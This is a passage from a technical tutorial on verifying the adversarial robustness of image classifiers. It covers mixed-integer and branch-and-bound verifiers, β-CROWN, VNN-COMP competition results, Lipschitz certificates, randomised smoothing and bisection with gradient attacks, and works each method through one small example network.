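a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

δ = 0 or 1

If δ = 1, the fourth line becomes a ≤ z, so a equals z and the unit is on. If δ = 0, the third line forces a to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the unit is off. Stable units don't need a δ. For an ℓ∞ ball, the rest of the query is already linear, so the solver can minimise the margin subject to all these constraints and return the exact answer.

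If δ can be any number from 0 to 1, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation from the previous section. For the worked network at ε = 0.25, this relaxed program has a minimum of −0.19. This minimum can occur at the input (0.75, 0.5) with both δs equal to 0.75, which allows each ReLU to output 0.375 when its true output is 0.25. Requiring each δ to be 0 or 1 raises the minimum to the true value, 0.06.

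Any valid limits l and u give the same final answer, but loose limits make the search longer because they widen the triangles and can add a δ for a unit that is actually stable. So when the verifier α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, it first computes tight limits with α-CROWN.

### Branch-and-bound on neurons

Mixed-integer solvers work by branch-and-bound, and so do most dedicated verifiers, but the dedicated ones usually replace the solver's linear programs with faster bound propagation. A typical procedure is:

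1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current case. If the bound is positive, the case is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, for instance by running the network on the input where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is zero or negative, the query is falsified.
3. If there is no counterexample so far, choose an unstable unit and split the case in two, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.
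4. Continue until no cases are left, which verifies the query, or until time runs out.

Each split removes the relaxation error of one unit. After enough splits, no relaxation is left and the bounds can be exact, which makes the method complete. The order of the splits greatly affects how many are needed, so verifiers estimate which unit to split for the largest improvement in the bound.

The worked network needs only two splits. Before any splitting, the linear bound on its margin is 0.56 − 3ε, or −0.19 at ε = 0.25. Splitting on z1 gives two cases:

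- **z1 ≤ 0.** The first ReLU outputs zero. The second is at most z2/2 + ε, and z2 is at most 2ε, so the margin is at least 0.56 − 2ε.
- **z1 ≥ 0.** The first ReLU outputs z1, and the margin is at least 0.56 − z1 − (z2/2 + ε). At d1 = d2 = ε this is still 0.56 − 3ε, so the case needs another split.

Splitting the second case on z2 gives:

- **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0.** The margin is exactly 0.56 − z1, which is at least 0.56 − 2ε.
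- **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0.** The margin is exactly 0.56 − z1 − z2 = 0.56 − 2d1, which is also at least 0.56 − 2ε.

The three finished cases cover the whole ball, and each has the same bound. At ε = 0.25 that bound is 0.06, so the network is verified. The same three cases verify the network at every ε below 0.28, which agrees with the exact threshold from the algebraic shortcut.

At ε = 0.30 the bound in each case is −0.04, but the verifier can settle the query without splitting. Its first linear bound is 0.56 − 2ε − d1, which is lowest where d1 = 0.30, for example at the input (0.8, 0.5). Running the network on that input gives z1 = z2 = 0.3 and a margin of 0.56 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.04. The input is therefore a counterexample, which falsifies the query. The proof at 0.25 took five bound computations, while the refutation at 0.30 took one bound computation and one run of the network.

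### Branch-and-bound on inputs

A verifier can also cut the ball itself into smaller boxes. This works for any activation function, and with small enough boxes even plain intervals can give a proof. Suppose the verifier cuts the range of d2 in the worked network, from −ε to ε, into k equal strips. In a strip where d2 runs from b to c, intervals give z1 ≤ ε + c and z2 ≤ ε − b. The margin is therefore at least 0.56 − 2ε − (c − b), and since each strip has width 2ε/k, this is positive when

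k > ε / (0.28 − ε)

At ε = 0.25, nine strips are enough. At 0.27 it takes 28, and at 0.279 it takes 280. The strips have to shrink as ε approaches ε*, which is one reason timeouts cluster near ε*. Splitting on the signs of z1 and z2 needs only three cases at each of these values.

Input splitting is most useful when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2^784 for an MNIST image. ACAS Xu, the standard example with five inputs, is a set of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner and colleagues recall that queries on these networks originally took seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, PyRAT, can split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger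 ones.

### How β-CROWN uses the split constraints

Splitting a neuron adds a constraint such as z1 ≤ 0. The closed-form bound from the previous section minimises over the whole ball, so it does not include that constraint. A linear program could include it, but solving one for every case is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) keeps the closed form and adds the constraint to it with a multiplier β.

For example, suppose that at ε = 0.25, in the case z1 ≤ 0, the linear lower bound on some margin is

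0.3 − 2d1 − d2

Over the whole ball its minimum is −0.45, at d1 = d2 = 0.25. But z1 = d1 + d2 is 0.5 at that point, so the point is not part of this case. For every input that is, z1 is zero or negative, so adding βz1 with β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression. The result,

0.3 − 2d1 − d2 + β(d1 + d2),

is therefore still a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 1 it simplifies to 0.3 − d1, whose minimum over the whole ball is 0.05, and this proves the case. With β = 0.5 the minimum is −0.2, which is valid but too low to prove anything. For a constraint z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz instead.

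In a deep network, the method adds this term when the backward substitution reaches the split unit's layer, then continues down to the input. Every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the βs and the α-CROWN slopes together by gradient steps. These computations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many cases at once.

### Learning from finished cases

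Another family of verifiers grew out of satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a logical formula whose parts are statements in some mathematical theory, here linear inequalities. One component assigns on/off states to the units, and another checks whether any counterexample input could produce those states. If none could, the solver identifies which of the states conflict and adds a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

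In the worked network at ε = 0.25, no counterexample exists when z1 is off, and by symmetry none exists when z2 is off. A solver that has learned both rules only has to check the case where both units are on. NeuralSAT, one of the leading tools, combines this kind of learning with relaxations like those of the previous section. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation) and infers some of them during branch-and-bound, so the two approaches now have much in common.

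Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen instead save work by verifying several images together. Their complete verifier, BaVerLy, analyses several balls separately through the early layers, merges them at an intermediate layer, and verifies the remaining layers with one mixed-integer program. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy checks the suspect ball alone and continues with the others. Merging the balls at the input would usually be too imprecise, because even the closest two images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in ℓ∞, and a set that contains both balls makes more units unstable. BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking images one by one, and at best 4.1 times as fast, cutting the total from 24 hours to 6.

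### What current tools can solve

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs all the tools on computers of equal cost. In 2025 it had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants voted for, and 9 extended ones. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The scoring was the same as in 2026, with a heavy penalty for wrong answers. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100.

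In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first in the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN missed most of its points on one image benchmark, where the tool NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors in the counterexamples, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and α,β-CROWN received the full 1,600 points.

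The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won the regular track again, scoring 2,344.0 out of 2,400 points and solving 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94%). A new tool, Vibecheck, came second with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,725.5.

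SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits, gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. In the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but it produced only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because it ran without a GPU and some of the benchmarks leave out queries that plain CROWN can prove.

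The table shows the share of queries that α,β-CROWN solved, by proof or counterexample, on ACAS Xu and five image benchmarks. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs, and VGG16 is a large image classifier from 2014. Vision transformers use the same attention mechanism as language models.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
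|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are not certified accuracies. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN can verify, so ordinary test images would be easier on average. On traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples in both years but proved no query robust. The queries also seem to change from year to year (VGG16 had one counterexample in 2025 and none in 2026), so a difference of one or two points means little.

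A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, which have only two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG16 queries. Some of those queries change only one pixel, which leaves most of the early units with fixed values. The transformer queries let every input value change by up to 1/255, and attention involves products and exponentials that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

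In 2026 a tool called Act reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That result deserves some suspicion because the benchmark excludes images with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "verified" would probably get a perfect score. Act also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Even networks trained to be easy to certify can take a long time to verify. For a new 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 queries timed out. The share was 14.3% for one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, but 1.3% for networks of the same two designs trained for and tested at 8/255. Raising ε makes a given network harder to verify, but a network trained for a larger ε can be easier to verify at that ε than another network is at a smaller one. Kaulen then picked 60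 queries, mostly slow ones, for the competition, where the best result was 63.3%, by α,β-CROWN.

### Changing three to six pixels

For ℓ0 perturbations, a verifier also has to branch on which pixels change. Deng and colleagues do this with FocusBranch, which starts from a linear bound on the margin. Each pixel can lower that bound by some maximum amount, so if ε pixels can change, the worst case subtracts the ε largest of these maximums.

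Suppose an image has six pixels, any three of which can change. The linear bound is 1.1 at the original image, and the pixels can lower it by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Subtracting the three largest amounts leaves −0.1, so the query is undecided. If at least one of the changed pixels is among the last three, the bound can fall by at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0, which leaves 0.1 and proves that case. The only remaining combination is the first three pixels. Fixing the other pixels tightens the limits inside the network, so the verifier has a better chance of proving this case too.

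FocusBranch divides a case either by fixing one more pixel as changed or by covering many combinations with a few larger sets of pixels. A case that is still undecided and can't be divided further goes to a mixed-integer solver. On one MNIST network with five changed pixels, the full method proved 61 of 70 queries, compared with 49 when it could only fix pixels and 56 when it could only use the larger sets.

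Deng and colleagues tested eleven networks for 28×28 images at each value of ε from 3 to 6, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. Before verification, they removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample.

| Pixels changed | Possible choices of pixels | Queries left after the attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10^7 | 940 | 940 (100%) |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) |
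| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) |

Including two more networks that were tested only at three pixels brings the overall share at three pixels to 99.8%. At five pixels, the strongest earlier verifier proved only 375 of the 740 queries, so many of those it left undecided were robust.

FocusBranch proved all 940 queries in the first row robust to three changed pixels. At six pixels, the attack found counterexamples for 294 queries and FocusBranch proved 367 robust. The other 279 had neither a proof nor a counterexample from the attack.

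## Certifying larger networks with Lipschitz bounds and random noise

Relaxation and branch-and-bound both follow the perturbation ball through the network layer by layer, which becomes slow or imprecise in large networks. Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing avoid this. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes, so a single run of the network is enough to certify a radius. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common prediction, and a larger majority certifies a larger radius. Both methods work on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with networks of hundreds of millions of parameters or more.

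### The Lipschitz certificate

The margin m is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

If m(x) is positive, the input must move by at least m(x)/L before the margin can reach zero, so the certified radius is m(x)/L in the norm used to define L.

Many papers bound the Lipschitz constant L of the whole list of scores instead of the margin's. The ℓ2 radius is then m(x)/(√2 L), as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks. The √2 appears because a change of length s in the list of scores can lower the top score by s/√2 and raise a rival by the same amount, which reduces the margin by √2 s.

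Computing the smallest valid L for a network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. For ℓ∞, the constant of an affine layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For ℓ2, it is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1 in both norms.

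In the worked network, each row of the first layer has two weights of magnitude 1, so that layer's ℓ∞ constant is 2. The output layer subtracts two ReLU outputs, so its constant is also 2. The product is L = 4, which certifies a radius of 0.56/4 = 0.14, the same radius that interval bounds certify.

The true Lipschitz constant L is 2. When both units are on, the margin is 0.56 − 2d1. When only one is on, it is 0.56 − d1 − d2 or 0.56 − d1 + d2, and when both are off, it is constant. The margin therefore changes by at most 2ε if neither coordinate moves by more than ε. With L = 2, the certified radius is 0.28, which equals the critical epsilon.

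Like the interval bound, the product is too large because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. These errors multiply with depth, so if each of 20 layers contributes 10% too much, the product is 6.7 times too large and the certified radius 6.7 times too small. Methods that analyse the layers together can give tighter bounds. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports tightening a bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58, which makes the certified radius 2.6 times as large for the same margin.

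Even the exact L can underestimate the threshold for a particular input, because it has to cover the steepest part of the whole input space. If the worked network's centre were (0.2, 0.5), both units would be off and the margin would again be 0.56. L = 2 would certify the same epsilon of 0.28, but the true threshold would be 0.43.

### Building networks with a small L

Scaling down the scores doesn't help, because it reduces the margin and L by the same factor. The network needs a large margin relative to L, and the product of the layer constants has to be close to the true L.

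Orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the ℓ2 length of every vector, are the main tool for this. For example, the first-layer rows of the worked network, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular and have length √2, so the layer stretches every vector by exactly √2. The output layer also has a Lipschitz constant of √2. The product of the two constants, 2, is exact in ℓ2 and certifies a radius of 0.28. In ℓ∞, multiplying the layer constants of the same network gave only half the true threshold.

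Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get such matrices:

- Add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the weight matrices move away from orthogonality. This gets close to L = 1 but doesn't guarantee it.
- Train unrestricted parameters and convert them into weights with a formula that always gives a constant of at most 1. The simplest formula divides a matrix by its spectral norm.
- Start with orthogonal matrices and change the optimiser so that every training step leads to another orthogonal matrix.

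The training loss also has to reward large margins. Otherwise, a network with L = 1 gives certified radii that are correct but close to zero.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third approach in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Convolutions, the standard operation for combining neighbouring pixels, were an obstacle. *LipNeXt* proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign. The networks therefore use plain shifts, with orthogonal matrices in between to mix the channels. Instead of applying ReLU, they take the absolute value of some channels, which keeps the size of negative values that ReLU would discard.

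Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant L, because they multiply the input by itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Lipschitz certificates also usually assume exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples caused by rounding, which a later section discusses.

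### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new one, g. To classify x, g considers copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every input number, and returns the class that f is most likely to give them. Let p be the probability of that class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, g returns the same class for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

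R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.841 gives Φ⁻¹(p) = 1 and a radius of 0.25. A radius of 0.30 needs Φ⁻¹(p) = 1.2, or p = 0.885.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would make g fail soonest. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance t, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. All we know about f is that it gives the winning class to a share p of the original cloud. The move does the most damage if that share lies entirely on the side the cloud is leaving. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst f is therefore linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − t away, and the winning class has probability

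Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ)

This is above one half exactly when t < σΦ⁻¹(p). The same linear classifier shows that no larger radius can be proved from p alone. If the probability p_B of the runner-up class is also known, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is larger than σΦ⁻¹(p) when several classes share the remaining votes.

Smoothing can also be understood as a Lipschitz certificate. Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance in the input, so dividing it by L = 1/σ gives the same radius. The noise gives g a known Lipschitz constant even if f has a very large one or none, so smoothing works with transformers and, in principle, with any program that returns a class.

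### Estimating p by sampling

Computing p exactly is impractical for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues first run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then run it on 100,000 new copies, count the votes for that class, and compute a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, it replaces p in the formula. Otherwise, the procedure abstains. To certify a radius of 0.30 at σ = 0.25, about 88,800 of the 100,000 votes must go to the guessed class.

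The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p is only

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.81. At σ = 0.25 the radius therefore cannot exceed about 0.95, however robust g really is. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 1.09.

A larger σ raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples per image. The table shows certified accuracy at four ℓ2 radii:

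| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 samples, the limit is about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

Sun and colleagues then chose σ separately for each image. Because an attacker could change the image so that the system picks a different σ, they used a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certified its choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the total error probability is the sum of the two error probabilities. This method certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, fewer than with the best fixed σ in the table, but unlike σ = 0.25 it also certified images at radii above 0.8.

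The base classifier has to be accurate on noisy images, and ordinary networks are not. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compared CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5 and found that smoothing certified 41.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 for a network trained on noisy images, but 0.8% for one trained without noise. Another option is to put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The networks in the table above do this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

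### What an ℓ2 radius guarantees in ℓ∞

For an MNIST image, robustness within an ℓ2 radius guarantees robustness within an ℓ∞ radius only 1/28 as large. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.009, or just over two grey levels.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison in which two smoothing methods certify 99.0% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.25. The radius is measured in ℓ2, so the result provides almost no information about whether a network is robust at an ℓ∞ epsilon of 0.25.

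A guarantee at 0.25 in ℓ∞ would need an ℓ2 radius of 7. With 100,000 samples, that radius would require a σ of at least 1.84, on pixels that range from 0 to 1. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that smoothing's best ℓ∞ results have come from converting ℓ2 radii this way.

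### How smoothing differs from a deterministic proof

The guarantee applies only to g. Suppose f is wrong only in a small region very close to x. Few noisy copies of x land there, so p is high and g gets a large certified radius, even though f has a counterexample within that radius. Certifying g therefore gives no guarantee for f deployed without the noise.

The smoothed network's certified radius can also be smaller than the radius within which the original network is robust. For the worked network with σ = 0.25, p is about 0.829, which gives the smoothed version a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.238, while the original is robust up to 0.28.

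Each certificate can also be wrong, with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images could contain up to ten wrong certificates on average. This risk comes entirely from estimating p, not from the theorem.

The third difference is computing time. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network. With random noise, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one GPU in 2019. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for ImageNet's 50,000 test images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

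Predicting a class without a radius takes much less computation, but it still requires many runs of the network. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit these abstentions, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius may leave the winning class with barely more than half the votes, causing the system to abstain.

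### When random noise rarely causes an error

Smoothing uses random noise to prove something about every perturbation up to a certain size. Other methods also give probabilistic guarantees, but about the noise itself. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the probability that random noise of limited size changes the prediction. It uses the linear bounds that CROWN computes to calculate how likely the lower bound on the margin is to stay positive when the input is random. On small networks, at 99.99% confidence, this allowed an ε up to 78.9% larger than CROWN's worst-case result.

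A network can be likely to withstand a random perturbation without being robust to every perturbation. At ε = 0.30, the worked network has counterexamples, such as (0.8, 0.5), but the margin is positive with probability 96.6% at a point drawn uniformly from the ball. This probability is useful if the perturbations come from a noisy sensor, but an attacker would choose a point from the other 3.4% of the ball.

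In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) use sampling inside a verifier. They estimate each neuron's limits from random points in the ball, then apply the usual linear bounds. The estimated limits are tighter than proven ones, and raised the certified ε by up to 3.62 times compared with worst-case methods. But a sample can miss a rare extreme value, so the answer holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99%. They describe probabilistic and provable methods as fundamentally different, and offer theirs as a complement for queries that verifiers leave undecided. A result of this kind should not count as "verified" in the sense used here unless it comes with a proof.

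### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives some of the highest results from 2025 and 2026. All radii are in ℓ2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column is the accuracy of the same classifier on unperturbed images.

| Dataset | Method | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 0.141 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
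| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 0.424 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 1 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 0.141 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 1 | 64% | 79% |
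| ImageNet | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 3 | 29% | 68% |

These radii are small. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by one grey level gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, more than the radius of 1 in the table.

Smoothing is far ahead of Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% at a radius of 1 in 2019. Part of its lead comes from large pretrained denoisers and classifiers, which Lipschitz networks cannot use directly. On CIFAR-10 the gap is smaller, and the Lipschitz network loses less accuracy on unperturbed images. The smoothing figures are also less precise, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images and 500 CIFAR-10 images. Their 64% on ImageNet could plausibly be from about 54% to 73% on the full test set.

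Lin and colleagues report much higher numbers, including 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, for a network trained without noise. But they estimate p by sampling from a distribution fitted to a linear approximation of the network around the input, instead of running the network itself on noisy images. When they sampled a network trained without noise directly, the correct class won a certifiable majority on only 8.4% of images, even at a radius of zero. The 81.1% therefore applies to the approximation and should not be read as a guarantee for the smoothed network.

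Their comparison also lists 78.4% at a radius of 0.5 for UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise, which is stronger in some directions than others. This certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball, so UCAN's radius is comparable with those in the table only if it measures the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis.

### Certifying a number instead of a class

For a network that outputs a quantity, a Lipschitz bound L on the output directly gives a certified radius of δ/L, where δ is the largest allowed change in the output.

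Smoothing needs a different formula, because there is no vote to count. In July 2026, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, defined the smoothed output g(x) as the average of the network's outputs over noisy copies of x. Earlier methods guaranteed that the smoothed output stays close to the original network's output. Zhang and Frank guarantee that it stays within δ of g(x), which is the value the system actually reports. If C is the variance of the outputs over the noisy copies, the certified ℓ2 radius is

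R = σ √(ln(1 + δ²/C))

For example, suppose a network estimates an angle, its outputs have a standard deviation of 5 degrees (so C = 25), and the tolerance is also 5 degrees. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × √(ln 2), or about 0.208.

The variance alone doesn't reveal whether g is steep or flat near x, so the formula has to allow for the worst case. Zhang and Frank therefore also estimate the length G of g's gradient. A perturbation of length R can then change g by at most

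R·G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

and the certified radius is the largest R for which this is no more than δ. If G is 4 degrees per unit in the example, the radius rises from 0.208 to about 0.246. In tests on estimating the rotation angle of MNIST digits, adding the gradient gave larger radii than α-smoothing, the previous leading method. As in classification, C and G have to be estimated from samples, so the certificate again carries a small probability of error.

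## Finding the epsilon at which a network fails

A verifier answers a query about one value of ε, so locating the critical epsilon ε* takes a series of queries. The aim is to trap ε* between a lower limit that has a proof and an upper limit that has a counterexample, then narrow the interval between them:

1. Run an attack at a fairly large ε. If it finds a counterexample, the distance from the original input to that counterexample is the upper limit u.
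2. Run a verifier at a small ε. If it finds a proof, that ε is the lower limit l.
3. Query the midpoint of l and u. Try the attack first, because a counterexample settles the query without a long search for a proof. If the attack fails, run the verifier.
4. A proof raises l to the midpoint. A counterexample lowers u to the midpoint, or further if the counterexample is closer than that. An undecided query moves neither limit.
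5. Stop when u − l is below the precision needed, or when the time budget runs out.

Bisection can locate the epsilon at which a network fails. Each query the verifier decides at least halves the interval containing that epsilon, so nine of them narrow [0, 0.5] to a width below 0.001. Exact solvers can instead minimise the distance to a counterexample directly, but Bosman and colleagues preferred a search because it works with any verifier.

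### Gradient attacks

The gradient of the margin lists the margin's rate of change with respect to each input coordinate. Computing it takes about as much work as running the network a few times. An attack uses the gradient to decide whether to increase or decrease each coordinate.

The simplest gradient-based attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step that moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. This step would find the worst input in the ℓ∞ ball if the network were linear throughout it. Real networks are nonlinear, so the best direction changes along the way.

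Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵗ⁾ − η · sign(∇m(x⁽ᵗ⁾)) )

Here η is the step size, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient by −1, 0 or 1. P is the projection, which moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to the nearest allowed value. For an ℓ∞ ball it just limits each coordinate to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, and to valid pixel values if the property includes clipping. The attack succeeds as soon as the margin is zero or negative. (Many implementations increase the training loss instead of decreasing the margin, which has much the same effect.)

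On the worked network at ε = 0.30, the one-step attack from the centre can fail. At the centre, (0.5, 0.5), z1 and z2 are both exactly zero, where ReLU has a corner and therefore no derivative. Software usually sets the derivative there to zero, which makes the gradient (0, 0), so the attack does not move and the margin stays at 0.56. PGD started from the same point also stays there, however many steps it takes. If the software used a derivative of 1 instead, the gradient would be (−2, 0), and one step would reach the counterexample at (0.8, 0.5).

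Starting PGD from a random point in the ball mostly solves this. If at least one unit is on at the starting point, small steps lead to an input with a margin of 0.56 − 2ε, which is −0.04. If both units are off, as they are in a quarter of the ball, the gradient is zero and the attack is stuck again. The probability that ten independent starts all fail is therefore about one in a million.

Random sampling without a gradient does much worse than PGD. When counterexamples fill only 3.4% of the ball, twenty random points miss them all about half the time. At ε = 0.285, counterexamples fill only 0.9% of the ball, but PGD from a random start still finds one three times out of four.

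A failed attack therefore does not prove that the network is robust. VERONA, the package that Bosman's group released, runs the search automatically. Its *How to guides* list FGSM, PGD and a stronger combination of attacks called AutoAttack, and show how to plug in a custom verifier that returns SAT or UNSAT. If someone plugged in an attack and returned UNSAT whenever it found nothing, the search would count each failed attack as a proof of robustness. With the one-step attack above, it would report that the network in the worked example is robust at every ε it tried.

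### Bisecting the worked network

The earlier sections proved the worked network robust at 0.25 and found a counterexample at 0.30. Bisection with a complete verifier continues like this:

| ε | True minimum margin | Verdict | ε* lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.275 | 0.01 | verified | 0.275 and 0.30 |
| 0.2875 | −0.015 | falsified | 0.275 and 0.2875 |
| 0.28125 | −0.0025 | falsified | 0.275 and 0.28125 |

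After three queries the interval is 0.00625 wide and contains the exact answer, 0.28. A shortcut in this example is to move the counterexample (0.8, 0.5) back towards the centre. At (0.5 + t, 0.5) the margin is 0.56 − 2t, so the point remains a counterexample until t falls below 0.28. Moving a counterexample this way takes little computation for any network and often lowers u, though usually not all the way to ε*.

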